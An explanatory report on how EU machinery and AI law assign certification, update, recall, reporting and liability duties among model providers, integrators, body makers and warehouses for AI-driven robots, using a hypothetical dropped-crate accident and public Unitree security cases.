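A safety component can consist entirely of software. It must be intended to perform a safety function, meaning one that protects people from a risk, and its failure must endanger them. A company must also supply it separately from the machine, and the machine must be able to run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A program that stops an arm when a camera shows someone approaching would qualify, but a model that works out how to lift a crate would not, because its purpose is to move crates and the robot can do nothing without it.

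Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. For a short list of products they need a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to check products independently. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. For a machine, the notified body examines only the self-evolving safety system. An ordinary safety controller sold separately is on another list with less strict rules. Its maker can assess it without a notified body if it follows European standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

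The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells AI assessments, argues that the term includes frozen models, which stopped learning before they were sold, because their behaviour still comes from training. The recitals exempt software that can't learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen neural network can't learn or evolve, but it is hardly programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The recitals also give opacity and dependence on data as reasons for outside checks, and a frozen network has both. Intertek's reading therefore fits the purpose of the rule, though it stretches the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving".

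The European Commission's guide to the regulation should help, although it will not be binding and its chapter on AI safety functions isn't ready. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running report on the Commission's guide from the software company IBF Solutions, lists four chapters that the Commission has released, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. In October 2026 the editors of the Commission's guide had still not agreed on the draft of the AI chapter.

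### A model that only proposes movements

In the crate robot, the model proposes positions for the arm, and a separate safety controller with fixed rules limits speed and force. Because only the controller performs the safety function, the rule on self-evolving safety systems shouldn't apply to the model, even if it learns every day. The integrator can certify the robot without a notified body, and the model provider has no part in the certification.

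This result is sensible for collisions. If the controller reliably keeps the arm slow and weak enough, the model's output matters much less. But the regulation also requires control systems to prevent anything the machine is holding from falling, and limits on speed and force can't do that. The integrator needs another measure, such as a gripper that locks mechanically or a barrier that keeps people's feet away from the crates. If the integrator's risk assessment relies on the model to grip firmly, the model arguably performs a safety function. The robot would then need outside assessment if the model counts as self-evolving. No court appears to have ruled on this.

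The integrator therefore has to make the argument separately for each hazard. The argument would fail, for example, if the integrator removed a laser scanner and relied on the model to detect people. In its terms, Google tells customers not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, which helps it avoid having them relied on in this way.

The same question arises for Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, whose files can list the safe speeds and angles for an arm. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that whoever writes such a file may have written a regulated safety component. That is plausible if the software enforces the limits. But fixed limits don't evolve, so they would not require assessment by a notified body on that ground. If the file only gives the model the limits, people's safety depends on whether the model stays within them.

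A manufacturer that certifies its own robot still has duties concerning the model. If a robot has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its "defined task and movement space", and somebody must be able to correct the robot at any time. A connection to a remote device must not create a danger, so the integrator has to consider what happens if the provider's server sends a bad command or no command.

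The rules on records are weaker. The robot must record changes to the software installed on it, and a log of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years so that authorities can check compliance. A model on the provider's server is not installed on the robot, and the model isn't safety software either if the safety controller provides all the protection. Read literally, neither rule requires a record of the overnight update that preceded the crate accident.

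### Article 25 and the 2026 omnibus

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act could have helped integrators. It divides responsibility when several companies contribute to a high-risk AI system, one to which the Act's strict duties apply. A company takes over those duties if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

The original supplier must then help the company that takes over. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of the digital omnibus package, made this duty more specific in July. The supplier must provide enough technical documentation to check compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

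Article 25 also covers companies that supply a model or another component for a high-risk system. They must agree in writing with the company responsible for the system on the information, access and help they will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The omnibus added breaches of both duties to the offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

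Small integrators can rarely get such help by bargaining. Before the omnibus, a manufacturer of a machine with an AI safety component could have faced duties under both the AI Act and machinery law, as the law firm Cooley explains. But the omnibus left only a few articles of the AI Act applying to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 25 is not one of them.

The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. The omnibus does not tell the Commission to carry over Article 25. A manufacturer could therefore have to document and monitor another company's model without any right under these rules to that company's help.

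This gap matters most for robots that use AI to protect people. The crate robot would have been outside Article 25 anyway, because its AI would not be high-risk. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machinery rules require an outside assessment. A model that can drop a crate on someone's foot probably meets the first condition, since the amended AI Act includes any component whose malfunction endangers people's health, even if protecting them is not its purpose. But the machinery rules don't require an outside assessment when a separate controller performs all the safety functions.

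The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. For AI in products, they now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. For other listed uses, such as hiring, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The Machinery Regulation's start date did not change, so a robot with self-evolving person detection will need a notified body from January 2027, up to 18 months before the new AI requirements apply. Until European machinery standards for AI exist, its manufacturer can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

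Integrators may also get information through the AI Act. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that build on them, with an exception for many open-source models. Commission guidelines from July 2025 focus on models that produce language, images or video, so it is unclear whether a model that produces only movements is covered.

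### Robots that have to balance

A separate safety controller is less useful on a humanoid than on a fixed arm. Cutting the power makes most arms safe, but a humanoid without power falls over and may land on someone. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the energy to its actuators once it has stopped, but allows the power to stay on for operational reasons if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. A stopped humanoid could therefore remain standing, but only while its balancing software works.

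If a learned model controls a robot's legs, and its failure could drop the 70-kilogram robot on a worker, the manufacturer will find it harder to argue that the model performs no safety function. A company whose model controls the legs as well as the arms is therefore more likely to need an assessment by a notified body than one whose model only moves an arm.

Most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stay upright without active balancing, according to IEEE (2025), an association of engineers. When ISO, the international standards organisation, considered a new standard, it noted that its standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, its standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and its standard for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces.

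The new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill these gaps for balancing robots in industry, whether they have legs or wheels. Work began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component maker that takes part. By June 2026 the standard was a committee draft that experts were still reviewing, and it needs at least one more international vote. The planned European version excludes freezers and dangerous loads such as molten metal, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, an entry by the German standards body DIN. The standard does not cover shops or homes either.

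Companies can sell humanoids in Europe without waiting for the standard, because standards are voluntary. But a machine that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the manufacturer has to show in its own documentation how a balancing robot meets each requirement. A large humanoid maker can pay engineers to do this, while a small integrator may have to rely on whatever the body maker gives it.

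### New tasks after the sale

The regulation assumes that a machine has a specific application and that the manufacturer can assess the hazards and foreseeable misuse of that application. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) identifies attention to autonomy and self-evolving behaviour as a central feature of the new law. But the manufacturer must assess how it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve before the sale, and a robot running Skild's S1 can attempt a new task after watching a single video.

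Testing every task in advance is impractical. A robot that could handle 20 kinds of object in 10 ways at 5 workstations would have 1,000 combinations to test. If each needed the 50-hour test suggested earlier for one crate task, testing would take 50,000 hours, or almost six years without a break.

The manufacturer can instead certify limits, such as allowing any task with blunt objects under 10 kilograms, inside a marked area and below a certain speed. The safety controller can enforce the speed and the area, and a simple sensor can check the weight. No equally simple sensor can recognise every sharp or hot object, so the manufacturer would have to rely on the model, on the customer's instructions or on keeping people away. Forbidding such objects in the manual isn't enough if workers can be expected to ask the robot to fetch a knife.

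### One update to the warehouse robot

Suppose the integrator delivers the crate robot after 20 January 2027, and the model provider later replaces the model with one that makes the robot grip crates more loosely. Who must reassess the robot depends first on whether the integrator planned for such updates.

If it did, the integrator remains the manufacturer, and its original risk assessment should already have covered them. The integrator could have allowed only versions that pass an agreed test with heavy crates. If it has reason to believe that the new version makes the robot unsafe, it must immediately correct or recall the robot and inform the authorities.

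If the integrator did not foresee the update, it may be a substantial modification, which would make whoever carried it out the new manufacturer. Under the machinery test, the change must create a hazard or increase a risk, and it must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. If the looser grip makes it necessary to connect a light curtain to the safety controller, the update qualifies, and the model provider has to assess the robot and sign a declaration for it. If a fixed barrier or a return to the old version would solve the problem, the update probably doesn't qualify, even if it was dangerous.

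A model provider can reduce this risk by letting customers install updates themselves, since the customer then arguably makes the modification. It can also ask integrators to plan for its updates in their risk assessments. An integrator that agrees should insist on test results and a right to refuse updates, because it will remain responsible for future versions.

| Change to the robot | Who has to reassess it | What they have to reassess |
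|---|---|---|
| A new model version of a kind the integrator planned for | The integrator | Whether its risk assessment and tests still hold |
| An unplanned version that requires a light curtain connected to the safety controller | The model provider, if it installed the version itself | The modified robot, as its new manufacturer |
| Heavier crates, which the integrator did not foresee and which require a stronger base | The warehouse company, if it makes the change | Stability, strength, stopping distances and falling loads |
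| Self-evolving person detection in place of a laser scanner | Whoever becomes responsible for the modified robot, with a notified body | The detection system and its effect on the robot's other protection |

In the first two cases, the body maker has nothing to reassess if the new version stays within the limits the maker set for the body. The warehouse company has a separate duty as an employer to keep its equipment safe for workers, including after modifications. To do this, it has to know when the model changes, so its contract should require notice before every update.

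## Who can find the fault and stop the robots?

After an accident, even a warehouse that gets notice of every update needs someone to see what the robot did, find out why, correct the fault and, if necessary, take robots out of service. In the crate accident, these four abilities are split among different companies. The integrator, which will probably pay the worker first, needs help with most of them.

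### After the crate falls

The model provider runs the model on its own servers, so it received that morning's camera images and joint readings and sent back the movements. It also knows which version was running. Whether it kept any of this depends on its contract and its usual practice. The body holds other evidence, such as the gripper's sensor readings and the motor forces, but perhaps only the body maker has the software to read it. The warehouse has the crate, the witnesses and possibly a security camera. The integrator has its old test results and recordings, but nothing from that morning unless the others share it.

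An investigator looking for the cause would ideally give both versions of the model the same images and compare their grips. Only the provider can do this, and only if it kept the old version. Many robot models also build each chunk of movement partly from random numbers, so a replay may not reproduce the original grip. The investigator therefore needs a record of the movements the provider sent.

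The integrator can run its own test of the robot if the provider lets it use both the old and new versions. Suppose it moves 200 heavy crates with each, and the new version drops three while the old one drops none. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would put all three drops on the new one about one time in eight. The body maker also has to examine the gripper, and the warehouse has to weigh the crate, so no company can check every explanation alone.

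Each company can correct a different fault. The provider can restore the old version of the model within minutes. The integrator can record heavier crates and retrain the model, the body maker can replace a bad sensor, and the warehouse can stop overfilling crates or move the walkway. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires that someone be able to correct a robot at any time. Perlo and colleagues object that the regulation does not make clear whether this means adjusting movements as they happen or sending a new model, or who should be watching.

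The warehouse can stop its own robot at once with the emergency button, but it can't stop the same model at other sites. The provider can cut off every robot that depends on its servers, although each robot should first put down whatever it is holding. A body maker may be able to disable its own robots remotely, and an integrator can usually reach only the customers it set up. If the provider has published the weights, nobody can withdraw every copy.

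### One faulty update, many brands

Suppose the crate robot's model runs on 600 robots from six body makers, each robot moves 500 crates a day, and the new version of the model drops one crate in 100,000. The whole fleet drops three crates a day. A warehouse with ten robots sees one drop every 20 days and will probably blame bad luck. A body maker with 100 robots in the fleet would see one every two days if its customers reported every drop. The model provider could notice the pattern on the first day, but it also depends on someone reporting the drops.

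Governments usually use their recall powers product by product. Under European machinery law, the authorities deal with the manufacturer of each machine. If dozens of integrators installed the 600 robots, they might have to deal with dozens of manufacturers in several countries. In the United States, separate agencies handle recalls of cars and consumer products. The workplace safety agency regulates employers, and no federal agency has general power to recall robots sold for warehouses.

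Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes a similar gap for AI in general. The government institutes that test AI models in the United States and Britain can't order a recall, while the agencies with enforcement powers each cover only part of the field. Hilbert suggests a specialised agency modelled partly on the American drug regulator. It would need robot engineers as well as AI experts, because a recall order that made a humanoid collapse could injure someone.

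The EU has one power that might apply directly to a shared robot model, if such a model counts as general-purpose AI. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

The Takata recall shows that a regulator can manage a fault that many brands share. In 2015 the US vehicle regulator began to coordinate the replacement of Takata's airbag inflators and decided which cars would get new parts first. It could do this because it already had authority over every car maker involved. No regulator has similar authority over all the integrators and body makers that use one robot model.

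The best reply to these worries is that one correction can also reach every robot. A model provider could restore the old version on all 600 robots in an afternoon, while car owners had to take their cars to a workshop for a new inflator. For a provider that learns of faults quickly, this advantage may well outweigh the danger of spreading them.

However, the correction won't reach robots that run their own copy of the model and never go online. It may also work better on some robots than others. Hwang and colleagues found that changing only the gripper could ruin a model's performance, so a firmer grip that works on five brands could cause problems on a sixth. An unannounced correction can also hide the original fault. Perlo and colleagues note that China announced rules on remote updates for self-driving cars partly because such updates can conceal defects. An injured worker might never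 learn that the provider had found and fixed the cause.

A provider can limit the damage by releasing each version to a few robots first. If 30 of the 600 robots get the new version, they need 20 days to move 300,000 crates, which gives a 95 percent chance of at least one drop. About three crates fall in that time, compared with 60 if the whole fleet had switched. But a safety improvement would also reach the other 570 robots 20 days late.

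### Access through the body

A body maker can have as much control as the model provider, because its software runs underneath the model. The best public evidence comes from security research on Unitree's robots. Researchers often choose these robots because they are cheap and easy to buy, so the number of published flaws doesn't show that Unitree is less careful than its rivals.

In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found an undisclosed remote-access service on Unitree's Go1, a four-legged robot. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), outsiders could locate the robots, watch live video from their cameras and, in some cases, take full control. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been vulnerable at some point. A US congressman called it an intentional breach of national security, but Makris said the researchers couldn't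 tell whether it was deliberate or just "sloppy programming". Unitree blamed hackers who had obtained a key to another company's service. It shut the service down and said its newer models were unaffected by this flaw.

That September the same researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of four newer models, including two humanoids. An infected robot could take over others nearby without human help. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the researchers had contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them to customers.

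Unitree handled the next case much better. Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found new ways to take full control of its G1 humanoid. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree fixed the part of the problem on its own servers within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. He called the cooperation close to ideal. He had tested the attack's spread between robots on only two machines, so nobody knows how far it would go in a full warehouse.

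The flaws inside the robot were harder to fix. In late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that owners could install any software version that fixed them. As with models, a company can correct its own server much faster than machines in customers' hands. Other makers have similar problems. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes flaws in robot vacuum cleaners and a military-style robot dog, and notes that some of the flaws reported that week had no fix yet.

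A model can work properly and still end up in a robot that somebody else controls. Laflamme warned that an attacker could tamper with the G1's perception and switch off its collision detection. The model provider would keep receiving images and sending movement commands, and might notice nothing wrong. A safety controller helps only if nobody can change it over the network.

### How far each company can see

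A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps their suppliers and customers, but little beyond that. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this limit the accountability horizon in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. They add that even companies that deal directly with each other lack useful information. The provider of an AI service doesn't know all the ways its customers use it, and the customers don't know how the provider trained and tested it. They argue that in many cases no company knows enough to assess the risk of the whole system.

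They wrote mainly about online services, where one app may pass data through several companies that have never heard of each other. A robot's supply chain is easier to follow in some ways. The accident happens in a known place, the body normally carries its maker's name, and the warehouse is only two steps from the model provider.

What each company can see also depends on how the model reaches the robot. If the provider runs the crate robot's model on its own servers, it can see the warehouse through the robot's cameras, but the warehouse operator can't inspect the model. If the integrator downloads the model instead, the provider sees nothing, and the integrator can at least keep the old version and test it at any time.

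Only the provider can see the training data. If the looser grip came from recordings of another customer's light crates, neither the integrator nor the warehouse could find out. Instructions can be hidden too. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company in a language model's supply chain can add its own standing instructions and sees only those. If a robot takes written instructions, the provider could tell it to work quickly and the integrator could tell it to handle crates gently, without either seeing the other's instruction.

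Sharing documents would reveal much of this, but Reed and colleagues describe a risk that no document contains, because it arises only when the companies' products work together. The new version's grip may be safe with most grippers, and the gripper may be safe with most models, but the two together may drop heavy crates. Only a test of the complete robot would find this, so the integrator's right to test before an update is especially important.

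Finding every robot that uses a faulty model is also difficult. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces the links between about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents. But the map leaves out private deals, and the search started from 36 model developers that don't include Physical Intelligence or Skild AI. An investigator who wanted to warn every warehouse whose robots use the faulty model would still need the provider's customer list.

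### Blame on the nearest human

When a complicated machine fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash, because taking the blame protects the machine's reputation.

In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve jammed open. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in the relevant tank. Newspapers blamed human error. In another case, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France plane in 2009, and control passed from the autopilot to the pilots. The plane crashed, killing 228 people. Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of that type, but not on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots'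 confusion.

Elish doesn't deny that the pilots and operators made serious mistakes, but argues that reports about them left out the designers and managers who had made the mistakes likely. Elish also gives a counterexample in which the blame went to the manufacturer. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display indicated that the patient had received no dose, so technicians gave another, and only patients' reports of pain hinted at the malfunction. The public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation.

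The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument well. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. The driver was later the only person convicted. The crate accident looks more like the Therac-25, since nobody was supervising the robot when the crate fell. But a manager could still blame the colleague who filled the crate or the worker who walked too close.

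The remote staff who help robots when the model fails are in a more dangerous position. A crate that slips and falls one metre hits the floor in less than half a second. Someone watching ten robots on a screen can't prevent that, even if their job description makes them responsible for safety.

Elish writes about public blame in America rather than legal liability, and a few chosen cases can't show how often this happens. The law also offers some protection. In the Holbrook case, the judge let the claims against the integrator continue even though the technician had climbed over a wall. But Elish warns that an injured worker who accepts the blame may never make a claim. Without a claim, nobody will ask the provider for its records.

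### Which robot accidents someone has to report

Several reporting duties already reach robots, but they were mostly written for workplaces, dangerous products or computer security.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Does it cover the crate accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal workplace safety rules | The employer | Deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes | Only if the worker has to stay in hospital |
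| German accident insurance | The employer | Injuries that keep someone off work for more than three days | Yes, with two broken bones |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | The manufacturer, here the integrator | Machines it has reason to believe are dangerous | Yes, if the integrator suspects the robot |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | The manufacturer | Security flaws that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | No |
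| EU and US consumer product rules | Manufacturers and some sellers | Serious accidents or dangerous defects | No, because it is not a consumer product |

None of these rules would require the model provider to report the crate accident. The employer's report would probably describe a falling crate and a broken foot, and wouldn't have to mention that the model had changed overnight. If the same thing happened in three countries, each country's authority could record it as an ordinary workplace injury.

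The security rule covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so flaws that researchers publish first, like those in Unitree's robots, may not trigger it. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission has to add a replacement to the machinery rules, but that replacement may not cover a model that performs no safety function.

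### One responsible company for each robot

Perlo and colleagues want governments to name a responsible company for each robot, as the UK does for self-driving cars. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes a register that ties every AI system, including robots, to an identified person or company, so an injured worker would at least know whom to contact. The register would also let someone withdraw a system's authority to act.

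The main objection is that the named company may not control the robot. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, concludes from Cobbe and colleagues' paper that there is often no single company that can fairly be held accountable. In the crate accident, naming the integrator would change little, because European law already treats it as the manufacturer. The integrator still couldn't restore the old model or read the provider's records. Naming the provider would put in charge a company that has never seen the aisle. A register also can't do much about people who stay outside it, for example by running a downloaded model on a homemade robot.

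A named company would therefore be most useful if it had to answer calls, stop the robots and collect the evidence. It would need a legal right to the other companies' records and the power to refuse updates. Liability could stay with everyone who contributed to the fault. Liu (2026) similarly writes in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that "responsibility must follow control" and that each company's duties should match its own decisions.

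### Records and event recorders

Liu also wants records that connect each model version, with the integrator's settings, to what happened at the site. Large users and suppliers would regularly report which model they run, who provided and installed it, where it works and for how many hours. In Liu's warehouse example, they would also report safety incidents. These figures could show that one version causes more accidents per hour than another, whatever the robot's brand.

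However, Liu designed the scheme mainly to track how robots affect jobs, and a periodic summary might miss an update that arrived the night before an accident. An investigator needs a record for each robot with the exact time of every change. Such a record would take up almost no storage space. Liu accepts that companies may manipulate the figures, that reporting costs money and that some of the data is confidential, and proposes outside checks, lighter duties for small users and limits on who can see the data. To cover suppliers abroad, Liu would apply the reporting duty to anyone who sells or uses robots in the country.

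A record of versions doesn't show what the robot's sensors detected. Perlo and colleagues therefore propose compulsory event recorders, like aircraft black boxes, that keep the sensor data and, if possible, the model's reasoning from the minutes before an accident. Storage is not an obstacle, because four cameras that each produce two megabits a second generate about 600 megabytes in ten minutes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

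Deciding when the recorder should save its data is harder. If it saved only when the safety controller stopped the robot, it would have missed the crate accident, because the arm never exceeded its limits. The robot would have to detect a dropped load, or the warehouse would need a button that saves the last ten minutes. Somebody would have to press it before the robot resumed work and recorded over the evidence.

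Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that recorders also threaten privacy, since they create another store of data that hackers could steal. The Unitree cases make this a practical concern. An employer could also use the recordings to watch its staff. Keeping only the minutes around an accident, encrypting them and limiting who may open them would reduce both risks but not remove them.

The Machinery Regulation already requires some machines to record the decisions of their safety software and keep the data for a year. Keeping the data that long also meets the AI Act's six-month minimum, although Perlo and colleagues saw a contradiction between the two laws. The larger problem is that the duty covers only safety software, which probably leaves out the crate robot's model.

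### Shared funds

Even good records will leave some accidents unexplained. Hilbert suggests that AI companies could pay into a common fund for these cases. American vaccine makers pay a tax on every dose, and the money compensates people a vaccine may have injured. About 60 percent of the awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear plant operators share an insurance pool, and companies that pollute a site can each be liable for their part of the cleanup.

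Suppose a compensation fund charges $500 a year for every robot in a country. With 10,000 robots, it collects $5 million, enough for 50 claims of $100,000 before administration costs. Victims can be paid without anyone proving which company loosened the grip, even if the integrator is bankrupt.

But a flat fee doesn't reward companies for being careful. If one provider's model causes $250 of injuries per robot each year and another's causes $750, both pay $500, and the safer provider subsidises its rival. The fund could charge according to each model's accident record, but it would need the reports and version records that are missing today. It could also reclaim money from a company once investigators find the fault, and Hilbert intends such funds to complement ordinary liability.

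Employees already have something similar in workers' compensation, though it pays nothing for pain. A fund would therefore most help people outside the workplace, such as a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot, who may not know whose robot it was. Perlo and colleagues suggest that robots could identify themselves electronically, as drones in the United States must. This would help the pedestrian find the robot's owner, but not the company whose model controlled it.
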